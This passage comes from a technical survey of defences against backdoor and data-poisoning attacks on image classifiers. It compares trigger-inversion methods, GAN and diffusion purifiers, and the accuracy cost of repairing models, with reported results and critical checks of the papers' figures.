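| Patch (BadNets) | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 6 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 18 |
| Different for each image (IAD) | 4 | 19 |

DeepInspect also flagged two of the 20 clean models, and FeatureRE flagged one. Against IAD, DeepInspect correctly classified 55 per cent of all models, barely above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

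DeepInspect did far better against BadNets here than in TrojanZoo, where its average anomaly index for the same attack on CIFAR-10 was only 0.54. Wang and colleagues gave the defender ten clean images per class, so DeepInspect may have used real images instead of reconstructed ones. If so, poor reconstructed images cannot explain its failures on the other triggers.

FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the selected neurons' values, without fine-tuning. Across five combinations of dataset and attack, which included filters, warps and IAD, this reduced the average ASR from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. I-BAU, with the same ten images per class, left an average ASR of 7.29 per cent and lowered accuracy by about four to seven points.

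An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can weaken it. Wang and colleagues trained models with an extra loss that mixed the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, which reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98 to 65 per cent. The extra loss also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 94.3 to 87.4 per cent, which a customer might notice.

### Starting from the clean features (BTI-DBF)

FeatureRE has to try every class as the target and relies on a guess about how the trigger appears in the features. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which uses the defender's clean images to find the features the classifier needs for its ordinary task and treats the rest as possible backdoor features.

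It first learns a mask *m* by solving

$$\min_m\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\,h(g(x)\odot m)\big)-\ell\big(y,\,h(g(x)\odot(1-m))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is low when the selected features are enough to classify the clean images correctly. The second lowers the total when the remaining features give wrong answers. BTI-DBF then trains a generator, again a U-Net, with

$$\min_G\sum_x\Big[\big\lVert(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot m\big\rVert-\big\lVert(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\rVert\Big]$$

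while limiting the distance between *x* and *G*(*x*). The generator has to change an image so that its ordinary features stay the same and its other features change as much as possible. If the classifier has a backdoor, activating it is an effective way to do this.

Neither loss uses a target class, so one generator is enough for the whole model. Training it takes about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a third as long as the fastest method Xu and colleagues compared it with. BTI-DBF has no discriminator either.

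They trained ten models for each attack, with different target classes, and ran every method five times on each model. The table gives the percentage of these 50 runs in which the method identified the target class on CIFAR-10, where guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Blended noise | 100 | 92 | 100 |
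| Warp (WaNet) | 16 | 18 | 100 |
| Different for each image (IAD) | 18 | 22 | 100 |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 16 | 16 | 98 |

Neural Cleanse fails on the last three triggers. FeatureRE's low scores are more surprising, because it detected 18 of 20 warping backdoors and 19 of 20 IAD backdoors in its original tests.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain the gap. Xu and colleagues fed the generated images to the classifier and counted the predicted labels. FeatureRE's own test replaces features inside the network, so it can succeed even if the generated images do not activate the backdoor. The repair results support this explanation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FeatureRE still reduced the ASR of both backdoors on CIFAR-10 to below 0.4 per cent, so it must have selected the right neurons.

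### Repair does not always need the right trigger

BTI-DBF repairs the model by patching, with an extra loss that makes the features of each generated image match those of the original. Patching changes the features, so BTI-DBF runs five rounds, learning a new mask and updating the generator after each one. After only one round, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 21.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

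The table shows the ASR after repair with 5 per cent of the clean training data. The ImageNet models distinguish 100 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Before (%) | I-BAU (%) | FeatureRE (%) | BTI-DBF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.88 | 1.33 | 35.42 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, blended noise | 97.31 | 0.56 | 40.50 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 99.59 | 2.88 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 99.41 | 9.63 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
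| ImageNet, patch | 99.98 | 98.91 | 48.82 | 7.62 |
| ImageNet, blended noise | 99.99 | 98.41 | 99.99 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet, warp | 99.85 | 95.94 | 5.39 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet, IAD | 99.76 | 15.22 | 27.48 | 5.52 |

BTI-DBF was the only method to bring every ASR below 10 per cent. It reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points across the study's 16 models. FeatureRE did best against the warps and IAD on CIFAR-10, but it left much of the simpler backdoors in place, which suggests that patches and blended noise fit its assumption about the features less well.

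I-BAU searches for one pattern shared by all images, yet on CIFAR-10 it removed most of the warping and image-specific backdoors. A defender can therefore repair a model without reproducing its trigger, at least on small images. On ImageNet, I-BAU failed against a plain patch too, so its failures there are not due to unusual triggers.

Xu and colleagues also trained a second generator to undo the changes made by the first, so that incoming images could be cleaned without altering the classifier. They compared it with Februus, which cuts out one region and fills it in. On the CIFAR-10 model with the warp, Februus left an ASR of 49.6 per cent and reduced clean accuracy from 94.5 to 69.4 per cent. The second generator left an ASR of 1.6 per cent and a clean accuracy of 89.1 per cent. Februus was bound to do badly here because a warp has no single region to cut out. Its settings may also have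 been poor, because on GTSRB it lost 32 points of accuracy even on a model with a simple patch, and its original tuning rule would have excluded a setting with such a loss.

### When the mask fills up

Nothing in BTI-DBF's first loss limits the size of the mask. *BAN* argues that the mask can therefore fill with ones, because using every feature makes the clean images easy to classify. The second term of the generator's loss then disappears, leaving only

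$$\min_G\sum_x\lVert g(x)-g(G(x))\rVert$$

The generator can solve this perfectly by returning every image unchanged, which reveals nothing about a backdoor.

*BAN* reports that BTI-DBF can miss BadNets for this reason, since a patch backdoor stands out less in the features than a warp does. This conflicts with the 100 per cent detection in the original tests. Those tests started the mask at zero and ran the search for only 20 iterations, which may have stopped the mask from filling up. BAN corrects the problem by penalizing the sum of the mask's values, as Neural Cleanse does. Its detector also disturbs the classifier's weights to make a hidden backdoor more active, and it reports a detection rate about 10 per cent higher than BTI-DBF's.

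Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF against two attacks designed to make the backdoor's features harder to separate from ordinary ones. It still reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to below 2 per cent for both. The method was more sensitive to which layer the features came from. When they used earlier layers instead of the last convolutional one, it identified the target class of IAD in at most 32 per cent of runs.

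### Moving away from the true class (Isolate Trigger)

It is reasonable to infer that GangSweep and MESA fail on warps and IAD, but these comparisons did not test them. Sun and colleagues' *Isolate Trigger* tests both defenses, along with Neural Cleanse, but on other attacks: small patches, stripes across the whole image, several triggers in one model, a coloured square over the face, and a smile. Of these, only the smile differs much from image to image.

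GangSweep and Neural Cleanse had mixed results in these tests, and MESA did worse. MESA found 19 per cent of the infected classes on GTSRB, with both patches and stripes, and 50 to 60 per cent on faces. On MNIST, it found 38 per cent with a small patch and 88 per cent with two triggers. In its original tests, MESA had the trigger's exact size and placement rule, so some decline was likely when the triggers varied this much.

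Isolate Trigger uses a two-stage method. Earlier trigger searches often reproduce the target person's face, so the first stage, called Steps, instead pushes each image away from its true class and records which class it ends up in. A pair of classes is suspicious if images from one end up in the other unusually often and quickly. Steps runs one search per image rather than one for every class, and takes 0.53 seconds per image on the face models, compared with 57 seconds for GangSweep.

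The second stage restricts the search to the pixels most likely to hold the trigger. It needs a clean model *f_s*, which the defender trains on local data. For each position *i*, it slightly alters the image to get *x_i* and compares the effect on the suspect model *f* with the effect on the clean one:

$$E_i=\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert_2-\lVert f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Sun and colleagues expect ordinary features such as eyes to have the highest values, meaningless noise the lowest, and the trigger to fall in between. They keep the positions with values between two thresholds and search again there. They mention a "generative network" in their algorithm, but they describe gradient updates and give no adversarial loss or discriminator.

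In the main comparison, the full two-stage method found at least 98 per cent of the infected classes, except with the stripes on GTSRB, where it found 83 per cent. With four triggers in one model, it found 86 per cent on MNIST and 89 per cent on faces. Patching with the recovered triggers reduced the ASR to between 0.04 and 2.6 per cent in the main comparison and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues did not test the same repair with triggers from GangSweep or MESA, so the results do not show how much the more accurate triggers helped.

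The need for a clean model also limits the method. A defender with enough images to train a good clean model may not need the suspect model at all. If only a few images are available, the clean model may be a poor reference for the second stage.

Sun and colleagues also ran the method on clean models and found triggers that worked 74 to 90 per cent of the time. They called these natural backdoors and removed them by patching.

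## Purifying images with VQ-GAN and diffusion models (2024–2026)

A trigger search fails when it is designed for the wrong kind of trigger. Purification avoids the search by passing each image through a generative model that should reproduce ordinary image content but not the trigger. Februus did this for one region of each image. More recent purifiers usually process the whole image, and most use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. PureVQ-GAN (2025) uses a GAN instead and reports much faster purification.

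Some of these methods clean the images that reach a deployed classifier, as Februus does. Others clean the training set before training. The defender needs the training data for that, which most of the defenders discussed so far did not have, but if the cleaning works, the classifier never acquires a backdoor.

### Resampling the training images (PureGen)

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang et al., 2024) cleans training sets in which an attacker has altered a small share of the images, typically changing each pixel by no more than 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The labels stay correct and the changes are nearly invisible, so inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal them.

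One version of PureGen uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image *x* a number *E*(*x*), which is low for natural images and high for unlikely ones. Starting from the suspect image, it repeats the step

$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\,\nabla E(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon_\tau$$

where Δτ is the step size and ε_τ is fresh random noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise disrupts fine patterns. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images had significantly higher energy than clean ones, so these steps tend to remove the poison.

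The other version uses a diffusion model. It adds enough noise to an image to mask the poison, then removes the noise step by step. A diffusion model normally learns to generate images from pure noise, using as many as 1,000 noise levels. PureGen trains it on only the first 250, which makes it worse at generating new images but better at restoring slightly damaged ones.

Purification needs enough steps to remove the poison, but not so many that it removes detail the classifier needs. To choose the number, Bhat and colleagues measured how far a purified image was from the clean original and from its poisoned version. After about 150 steps of the energy-based model, or 75 of the diffusion model, the image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. A defender has no clean original to compare against, and the right number of steps depends on the strength of the poison, so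 these settings may not suit another attack. The energy-based model kept images closer to the originals, while the diffusion model worked better against stronger poison.

Bhat and colleagues also tried saving the images as JPEGs, since lossy compression discards fine detail. This needs no training and often worked better than the best earlier defences they tested, so a purifier has to outperform it to be worth using.

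### Replacing features with codebook entries (PureVQ-GAN)

*PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with PureGen's, replaces PureGen's many steps with one pass through a VQ-GAN. A VQ-GAN is an auto-encoder that represents images using only entries from a fixed list and is trained against a discriminator.

The encoder turns a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image into an 8×8 grid, with a vector *z_e* of 256 numbers at each position. The list, or codebook, holds 512 learned vectors of the same length, *e*₁ to *e*₅₁₂. At each position, the network replaces the encoder's vector with the nearest codebook entry:

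$$e_q = \arg\min_{e_k}\;\lVert z_e - e_k\rVert_2$$

The decoder then rebuilds the image from the 64 chosen entries.

Rounding to the nearest codebook entry erases many small changes but enlarges a few. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the codebook contained (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a clean image gives (0.9, 0.2) at some position and the poison shifts this to (0.8, 0.3), both vectors round to (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same input. But near the midpoint, a slight shift from (0.52, 0.50) to (0.48, 0.50) changes the entry from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

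Branch and colleagues argue that attackers cannot bypass the codebook or use a poison to control precisely which entries the network picks. They did not test an attacker who knows the purifier and designs the poison to push vectors across the boundaries between entries.

### The losses

Three losses train the network. The first compares the rebuilt image *x̂* with the input *x*:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

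The second keeps the encoder and the codebook close together:

$$L_{\text{VQ}} = \beta\,\lVert z_e - \text{sg}[e_q]\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z_e] - e_q\rVert_2^2$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the term in brackets as a constant. The first part moves the encoder's vector towards the chosen entry, and the second moves the entry towards the vector. With β at 0.25, the codebook adapts more than the encoder. Without this loss, the encoder's vectors could drift far from every entry, and rounding them would destroy the image.

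The third, *L*_GAN, is the standard GAN loss, with training images as the real samples and rebuilt images as the generated ones. The discriminator is a PatchGAN, which judges small patches of the image separately and is therefore sensitive to blur. The auto-encoder's total loss is

$$L_G = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda L_{\text{GAN}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Unlike DeepInspect and GangSweep, this is a GAN in the full sense.

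Branch and colleagues train the network on the same poisoned dataset that it will clean. They argue that the discriminator learns what natural images look like from the 99 per cent that are clean. That figure is misleading for a clean-label backdoor, because all the poisoned images belong to the target class. One per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500, or a tenth of the 5,000 images in that class. The discriminator is also trained to treat these 500 as real, so its training does not teach it to reject what they contain.

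### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments cover three attacks, each altering 1 per cent of the training images. Only Narcissus, a clean-label attack, plants a backdoor with a trigger. It adds a faint pattern to images of the target class, and the same pattern later activates the backdoor. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope poison the training set so that the classifier misclassifies particular test images without a trigger, much like the sample-targeted backdoors that CLEAR is designed to detect.

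Poison success is the attack success rate for Narcissus and the share of runs in which the attack worked for the other two. In the Bullseye Polytope test, the defender fine-tunes an existing classifier instead of training one from scratch. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Narcissus: poison success | Narcissus: accuracy | Gradient Matching: poison success | Gradient Matching: accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: poison success | Bullseye Polytope: accuracy |
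|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 94.89 | 44.00 | 94.84 | 46.00 | 89.84 |
| EPIC | 27.31 | 82.20 | 10.00 | 85.14 | 42.00 | 81.95 |
| FRIENDS | 8.32 | 91.01 | 0.00 | 91.15 | 8.00 | 87.82 |
| JPEG | 1.78 | 92.94 | 0.00 | 90.00 | 0.00 | 90.40 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64 | 90.99 | 0.00 | 90.93 | 0.00 | 91.53 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.39 | 92.92 | 1.00 | 92.98 | 0.00 | 87.52 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 1.64 | 94.61 | 0.00 | 92.80 | 0.00 | 91.43 |

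EPIC discards training images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and FRIENDS adds protective noise to every image.

PureVQ-GAN reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 43.95 to 1.64 per cent. JPEG compression reduced it to 1.78 per cent, a difference far smaller than the standard deviation of either result, about one percentage point. Little of the backdoor can remain either way, since a classifier that is wrong on 5.4 per cent of images would assign about 0.6 per cent of the other classes' images to any given class through ordinary error.

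PureVQ-GAN's advantage over JPEG is in accuracy, which is higher by 1.7 points on Narcissus, 2.8 on Gradient Matching and 1.0 on Bullseye Polytope. However, its 94.61 per cent on Narcissus looks unusually good. The same purifier scored 92.80 per cent on the same dataset with Gradient Matching, although the undefended classifiers were equally accurate and both versions of PureGen scored almost the same on the two attacks. JPEG's accuracy also differed by nearly three points between the two attacks, so the experiments may have used different settings for each. Branch and colleagues do not explain the gap, and it may be safer to expect PureVQ-GAN to reduce accuracy by about two points than by 0.3.

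The reported success rates of zero are also uncertain. Bhat and colleagues ran Gradient Matching 100 times and Bullseye Polytope 50 times. If Branch and colleagues did the same, no successes in 50 Bullseye Polytope runs would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

It is also unclear whether Branch and colleagues purified the test images in these experiments. They recommend doing so, whereas PureGen does not purify test images. If they did purify them, the network may have erased the Narcissus trigger before the images reached the classifier, and a low attack success rate would not prove that the classifier had no backdoor.

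### What the discriminator contributes

Branch and colleagues trained a version without the discriminator, leaving only the auto-encoder and codebook. It still gave strong protection against the poison, but its images were blurry and the classifiers trained on them were less accurate. The researchers do not report how much accuracy fell, so the size of the discriminator's contribution is unknown.

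The other ablations also suggest that the codebook is the main protection. Even with 64 entries, poison success was close to zero. Increasing the codebook to 512 entries improved accuracy, but increasing it further to 2,048 made little difference because the network used only 500 to 600. Enlarging the network from 5 million to 50 million parameters raised accuracy from about 88 to 92 per cent, and poison success stayed near zero. Branch and colleagues used 300 million parameters for the main results, though they found only marginal gains above 50 million.

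These results contradict part of the paper's explanation, which describes the discriminator as a second defence that rejects poison. In the experiments, its role was to keep the images sharp enough to train on.

### Checking the fidelity claim

Branch and colleagues report that purified images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 40 decibels on average and call this nearly lossless. PSNR expresses the typical pixel error on a logarithmic scale:

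$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error in brightness levels. At 40 decibels, it is 2.55 levels out of 255.

This is hard to reconcile with the size of the codebook. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the 64 positions carry 576 bits. A raw CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The decoder would have to restore almost every pixel from about 1/43 of the data. Natural images are predictable enough that some compression is easy, but this much compression with so little error would be remarkable.

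A network with 300 million parameters could in principle memorise the 50,000 training images and use the 576 bits to look them up. But it would then have memorised the poisoned images too, and the low attack success rates make that unlikely.

The meaning of the PSNR figure also depends on which image the purified one is compared with, which the paper does not specify. The poison may change a pixel by 8 or 16 levels. If it changes every pixel by 8, an image within 2.55 levels of the poisoned version is still at least 5.45 levels from the clean one, so most of the poison remains. A high PSNR would therefore be a bad result if measured against the poisoned input, but an excellent one if measured against the clean original. If the images never contained poison, a high PSNR would show only that the network preserves clean images.

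Another weakness is that the paper tests only one dataset of very small images, whereas PureGen also covers Tiny-ImageNet and CINIC-10. Its references for EPIC and FRIENDS point to unrelated papers, one about serving language models and one about membership exposure, so readers have to consult PureGen to identify the two methods. These citation errors do not change the results in the table, but they suggest the paper needed more careful checking.

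### Watching the label change (DataElixir)

PureVQ-GAN's experiments do not include the patch, blend and warp triggers that most other defences are tested against. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) purifies training sets poisoned with these triggers. Many of the poisoned images also have false labels, so the defender has to correct the labels as well as clean the images.

DataElixir first trains a classifier on the suspect data, so the classifier learns the backdoor. It then puts every training image through five rounds of added noise and diffusion, and uses the classifier to label the last ten images from each round. Suppose a picture of a bird carries a trigger and the label "airplane". The classifier predicts "airplane" while the trigger is intact and "bird" once the noise has destroyed it. For a clean picture of a bird, it should predict "bird" throughout.

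If at least 5 of the 50 results have a second label, DataElixir treats the image as suspicious. If all 50 have the same label and it differs from the one in the dataset, it treats the image as poisoned. An outlier test then identifies the target class, which has more suspicious images that change to a wider range of labels. DataElixir replaces the poisoned images with purified versions and corrects their labels. For uncertain cases, it uses a second classifier trained on the cleaned data.

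DataElixir requires the dataset and a diffusion model trained on similar, trustworthy images, but no list of known clean images. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it found 97.9 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the clean ones. The final classifiers had an average accuracy of 93.4 per cent and an ASR of 1.5 per cent. With a diffusion model trained on faces, accuracy fell to between 89 and 91 per cent in five of these attacks, but the ASR was below 1.4 per cent.

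DataElixir failed when Zhou and colleagues trained its diffusion model on images containing the same BadNets trigger. The ASR was 99.76 per cent, because the model had learned to restore the trigger along with the rest of the image. DataElixir corrected the labels of 85 per cent of the poisoned images, but with a tenth of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the remaining 15 per cent was about 700 images, enough to plant the backdoor. With the same diffusion model, it still worked against four other attacks.

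This failure matters for PureVQ-GAN, which always trains on the data it is supposed to clean. Both PureVQ-GAN and PureGen still worked when their own training data contained faint poison, but a bright square is easier to learn than faint poison. Each position in PureVQ-GAN's grid represents roughly 4×4 pixels, so a 4×4 trigger could get its own codebook entry. Branch and colleagues did not test this.

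In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an attack with its trigger hidden in a diffusion model's internal representation still succeeded 51 to 82 per cent of the time after purification with DataElixir.

### Painting over suspicious regions (TRIM)

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which protects a trained classifier that the defender can only query. TRIM needs the predicted labels, but no weights, training data or clean images. Like Februus, it cuts out part of an image and fills the gap, but it finds that part by experiment rather than from a heatmap.

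A public segmentation model first divides the image into regions. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since such a region is probably the main object or the background. It paints over each of the others in turn and queries the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then paints over all the suspicious regions together and returns the classifier's label for the result. It also stores the regions it has checked so it can skip similar ones in later images.

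TRIM uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to fill the gaps in large images. For CIFAR-10, it instead uses a classical OpenCV routine that spreads the surrounding colours inwards, so those results involve no generative filling.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average ASR of five attacks from 97.9 to 3.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9 to 85.8 per cent. On ten ImageNet classes, the average ASR fell from 78.5 to 5.1 per cent and clean accuracy from 81.6 to 76.8 per cent. Before TRIM was applied, one of the five ImageNet attacks barely worked, with an ASR of 10.5 per cent, while the other four averaged 95.5 per cent.

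TRIM loses accuracy because painting over a bird's head can change the label of a clean image just as painting over a trigger does, and TRIM then removes the head. It can also miss triggers when an image contains two and either is enough to activate the backdoor, because removing one at a time doesn't change the label. TRIM still reduced the ASR of a two-trigger attack to 3.5 per cent, possibly because one trigger was weaker. It did worst against the input-aware attack, which still succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time.

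Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy claim success against blended triggers, but the triggers in their main comparison were only 3×3 pixels. A trigger blended over the whole image would exceed the limit of a quarter of the image, and Februus could not cut it out either.

With Stable Diffusion, TRIM is too slow for most live systems. At 5.9 seconds per reconstruction, checking the roughly 50 regions in an ImageNet image would take nearly five minutes. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report about 7 seconds of inpainting per image, so the 5.9 seconds may cover many regions at once. The OpenCV routine takes 0.02 seconds.

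### Guiding the restoration with a description (SemPurify)

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs the whole image to destroy the trigger, then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. A blurred image can be restored in many ways, and the diffusion model might turn one object into another. SemPurify therefore records what the image shows before blurring it.

A public tagging model provides this record in two forms: a list of words such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a set of numerical features that capture finer detail. Both forms and the blurred image guide the diffusion model. In one example, a trigger made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the attacker had not trained the tagging model, so it did not list a dog. The defender needs no access to the classifier's weights, its training data or any clean images, but has to trust the tagging and diffusion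 models.

The table gives averages over five attacks, including patches, blends and a warp. BDMAE is the method from *Mask and Restore*, and ZIP is an earlier diffusion purifier. The last column is above zero even without a defence because it includes triggered images from the target class.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy on triggered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
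| CIFAR-10 | None | 89.36 | 99.89 | 10.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | BDMAE | 88.27 | 40.32 | 45.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZIP | 75.66 | 2.73 | 71.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | DataElixir | 88.57 | 1.32 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | SemPurify | 86.29 | 1.19 | 85.00 |
| GTSRB | None | 98.08 | 99.77 | 5.90 |
| GTSRB | BDMAE | 97.34 | 26.23 | 65.74 |
| GTSRB | ZIP | 81.30 | 6.77 | 75.29 |
| GTSRB | DataElixir | 94.83 | 13.62 | 34.34 |
| GTSRB | SemPurify | 90.81 | 2.35 | 85.76 |
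| Imagenette | None | 86.15 | 89.92 | 18.82 |
| Imagenette | BDMAE | 80.66 | 35.66 | 44.79 |
| Imagenette | ZIP | 81.25 | 6.61 | 78.79 |
| Imagenette | DataElixir | 86.25 | 34.37 | 55.73 |
| Imagenette | SemPurify | 83.71 | 3.18 | 82.57 |

SemPurify was the only method with an average ASR below 4 per cent on all three datasets, and it restored the correct label of triggered images most often. DataElixir's scores come from a reduced version, which Yu and colleagues used only to filter test images, without the retraining that produced its original results.

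SemPurify did worst on road signs, where clean accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by 16 points on the model with the warp trigger. A tag such as "road sign" does not identify the particular sign, so the diffusion model, like Februus's generator, may have redrawn some signs incorrectly.

SemPurify's numerical features contribute more to its defense than its tags. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, SemPurify performed about as well against most attacks without the tags as with them. The tags helped when the trigger was a faint cartoon elephant blended over the picture, raising clean accuracy from 73.4 to 79.4 per cent. With the tags alone, clean accuracy against BadNets was only 68.8 per cent.

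The experiments also show that high image fidelity can mean a defense has left the trigger in place. On warped images, BDMAE had a PSNR of 40.4 decibels, the highest in the comparison. Yu and colleagues explain that BDMAE returns nearly the same image when it fails to locate a trigger. After BDMAE, the warp still worked 57 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. SemPurify removed far more of the backdoor, with a PSNR between 20 and 28 decibels on triggered images.

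All these comparisons may be unreliable, because ZIP's results differ widely between studies. On CIFAR-10, against a patch attack designed to survive physical changes, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.8 per cent after applying ZIP, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 23.7 per cent. The two teams used triggers of slightly different sizes, and each was comparing ZIP with its own method.

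### GAN and diffusion purifiers compared

Speed is the main argument for PureVQ-GAN. Branch and colleagues say it is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that take many steps, but they report no measured times. The claim is plausible because PureVQ-GAN takes one step, while PureGen takes 75 or 150. But the time per step depends on the size of the network, and the defender must first train PureVQ-GAN for 100 passes through the data.

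Diffusion purifiers also differ greatly in speed. On 256×256 images, SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per image and DataElixir took 15.3 seconds on the same graphics card. At those rates, cleaning 50,000 images would take about seven hours with SemPurify and nearly nine days with DataElixir. A defender who cleans a training set runs the purifier on each image only once, whereas a filter for incoming images delays every prediction.

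*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) attributes the weakness of earlier generative purifiers to mode collapse in GANs, poor image quality in energy-based models and a lack of randomness. PureVQ-GAN largely avoids mode collapse because it reconstructs the input image instead of generating a new one. But it has no randomness, so an attacker with a copy of the network could compute its exact output for each poisoned image and keep adjusting the poison until it survives purification. The noise in PureGen makes this harder.

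The CIFAR-10 table is the only direct comparison between PureVQ-GAN and a diffusion purifier. Both stopped the three attacks equally well. PureVQ-GAN's accuracy was 3.6 points higher on Narcissus, 1.9 points higher on Gradient Matching, and equal on Bullseye Polytope. The GAN is therefore a reasonable choice for faint poison in small images, though JPEG compression is simpler and almost as good. Only the diffusion purifiers have published results against visible patches, blends and warps.

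## What removal costs in accuracy and what it leaves behind

A purifier that cleans incoming images leaves the classifier as it was, backdoor included. To remove the backdoor, a defender has to change the weights, which affects the classifier's answers to ordinary images as well as triggered ones. Most of the repairs described so far minimise some form of

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(y,\,f_\theta(x))\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\tau}\big[\ell(y,\,f_\theta(x\oplus\tau))\big]$$

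Here *f_θ* is the classifier with weights θ, τ is a recovered trigger, and *x* ⊕ τ is the image *x* with the trigger added. Both terms use the true label *y*. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, the second removes the response to the trigger, and λ sets the balance between them.

The share of stamped images in the fine-tuning set determines λ, even in papers that don't mention λ. If a share *s* of the images carries a trigger, the average loss is (1 − *s*) times the first term plus *s* times the second, which is equivalent to setting λ = *s*/(1 − *s*). λ was therefore 0.25 in Neural Cleanse, which stamped a fifth of its images, and 1 in GangSweep, which used equal numbers of clean and masked images.

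### What moves the balance

λ matters in practice because the defender fine-tunes briefly on a small sample, and the triggered images dominate at first. With unlimited data and training time, it might hardly matter, since a large network can probably satisfy both loss terms at once. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the true class's logit is one minus the probability the classifier gives that class. A clean image classified correctly with probability 0.95 contributes 0.05, while a triggered image whose true class gets 0.01 contributes 0.99. Even with λ at 0.25, the triggered image's gradient is about five times as large. These early steps weaken the backdoor but can also disturb weights that the ordinary task needs. A larger λ increases both effects, and varying the equivalent setting in BAERASER's experiments produced the same trade-off.

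The first term can repair the damage only where it causes errors on the defender's own clean images. With few images, the network can classify all of them correctly and still become less accurate on others, which is why I-BAU lost far more accuracy with 100 images than with 5,000. Poor images also weaken the second term, because the network learns to ignore the trigger on images unlike those it will classify in use. DeepInspect left about three times as much of the backdoor with reconstructed images as with real ones.

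If the generated trigger activates the backdoor but is unlike the attacker's trigger, patching can leave much of the backdoor in place, as in the MESA experiments. If the generated trigger contains real features of the target class, patching can reduce accuracy instead. Suppose the target class is "cat" and the generated trigger includes something like cat ears. Training on dogs with cat ears, labelled "dog", teaches the network to disregard ears, so it may misclassify real cats.

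In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) turn this into a requirement. The backdoored model should assign an ideal training example to the target class, while a model that never had the backdoor should give it the true label. The first kind of error can meet this requirement and still miss the attacker's trigger, but the second kind violates it.

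Repair lowers accuracy even when the defender has the attackers' real triggers. Fine-tuning CIFAR-10 models on real triggered images and a small clean set reduced accuracy from 90.3 to 87.4 per cent and the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.0 to 0.4 per cent, averaged over ten attacks. BTI-DBF, which has to generate its triggers, ended with 85.9 per cent accuracy and an ASR of 25.5 per cent. The two repairs also differ in their training procedures, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of trigger errors. But the loss of about three points with real triggers suggests that repair would still reduce accuracy with a better generator.

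### When a repair is worth its cost

DeepInspect's patching of the face model with the square trigger lowered the ASR by 90.2 points, from 99.9 to 9.7 per cent, and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Let *p* be the share of incoming images that carry the trigger. If all errors cost the same, the repair pays when the attacks it stops outnumber the ordinary errors it adds:

$$90.2\,p > 0.7\,(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{0.7}{0.7+90.2} \approx 0.8\%$$

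If 77 out of 10,000 images carried the trigger, the repair would stop as many attacks as it added ordinary errors, about 70 of each.

This calculation overstates accuracy on triggered images because it counts every stopped attack as a correct answer. The repaired model recognises only 70.1 per cent of clean faces. If it is equally accurate on triggered faces that it no longer assigns to the target, it identifies about 63 per cent of all triggered images correctly, and the threshold rises to 1.1 per cent.

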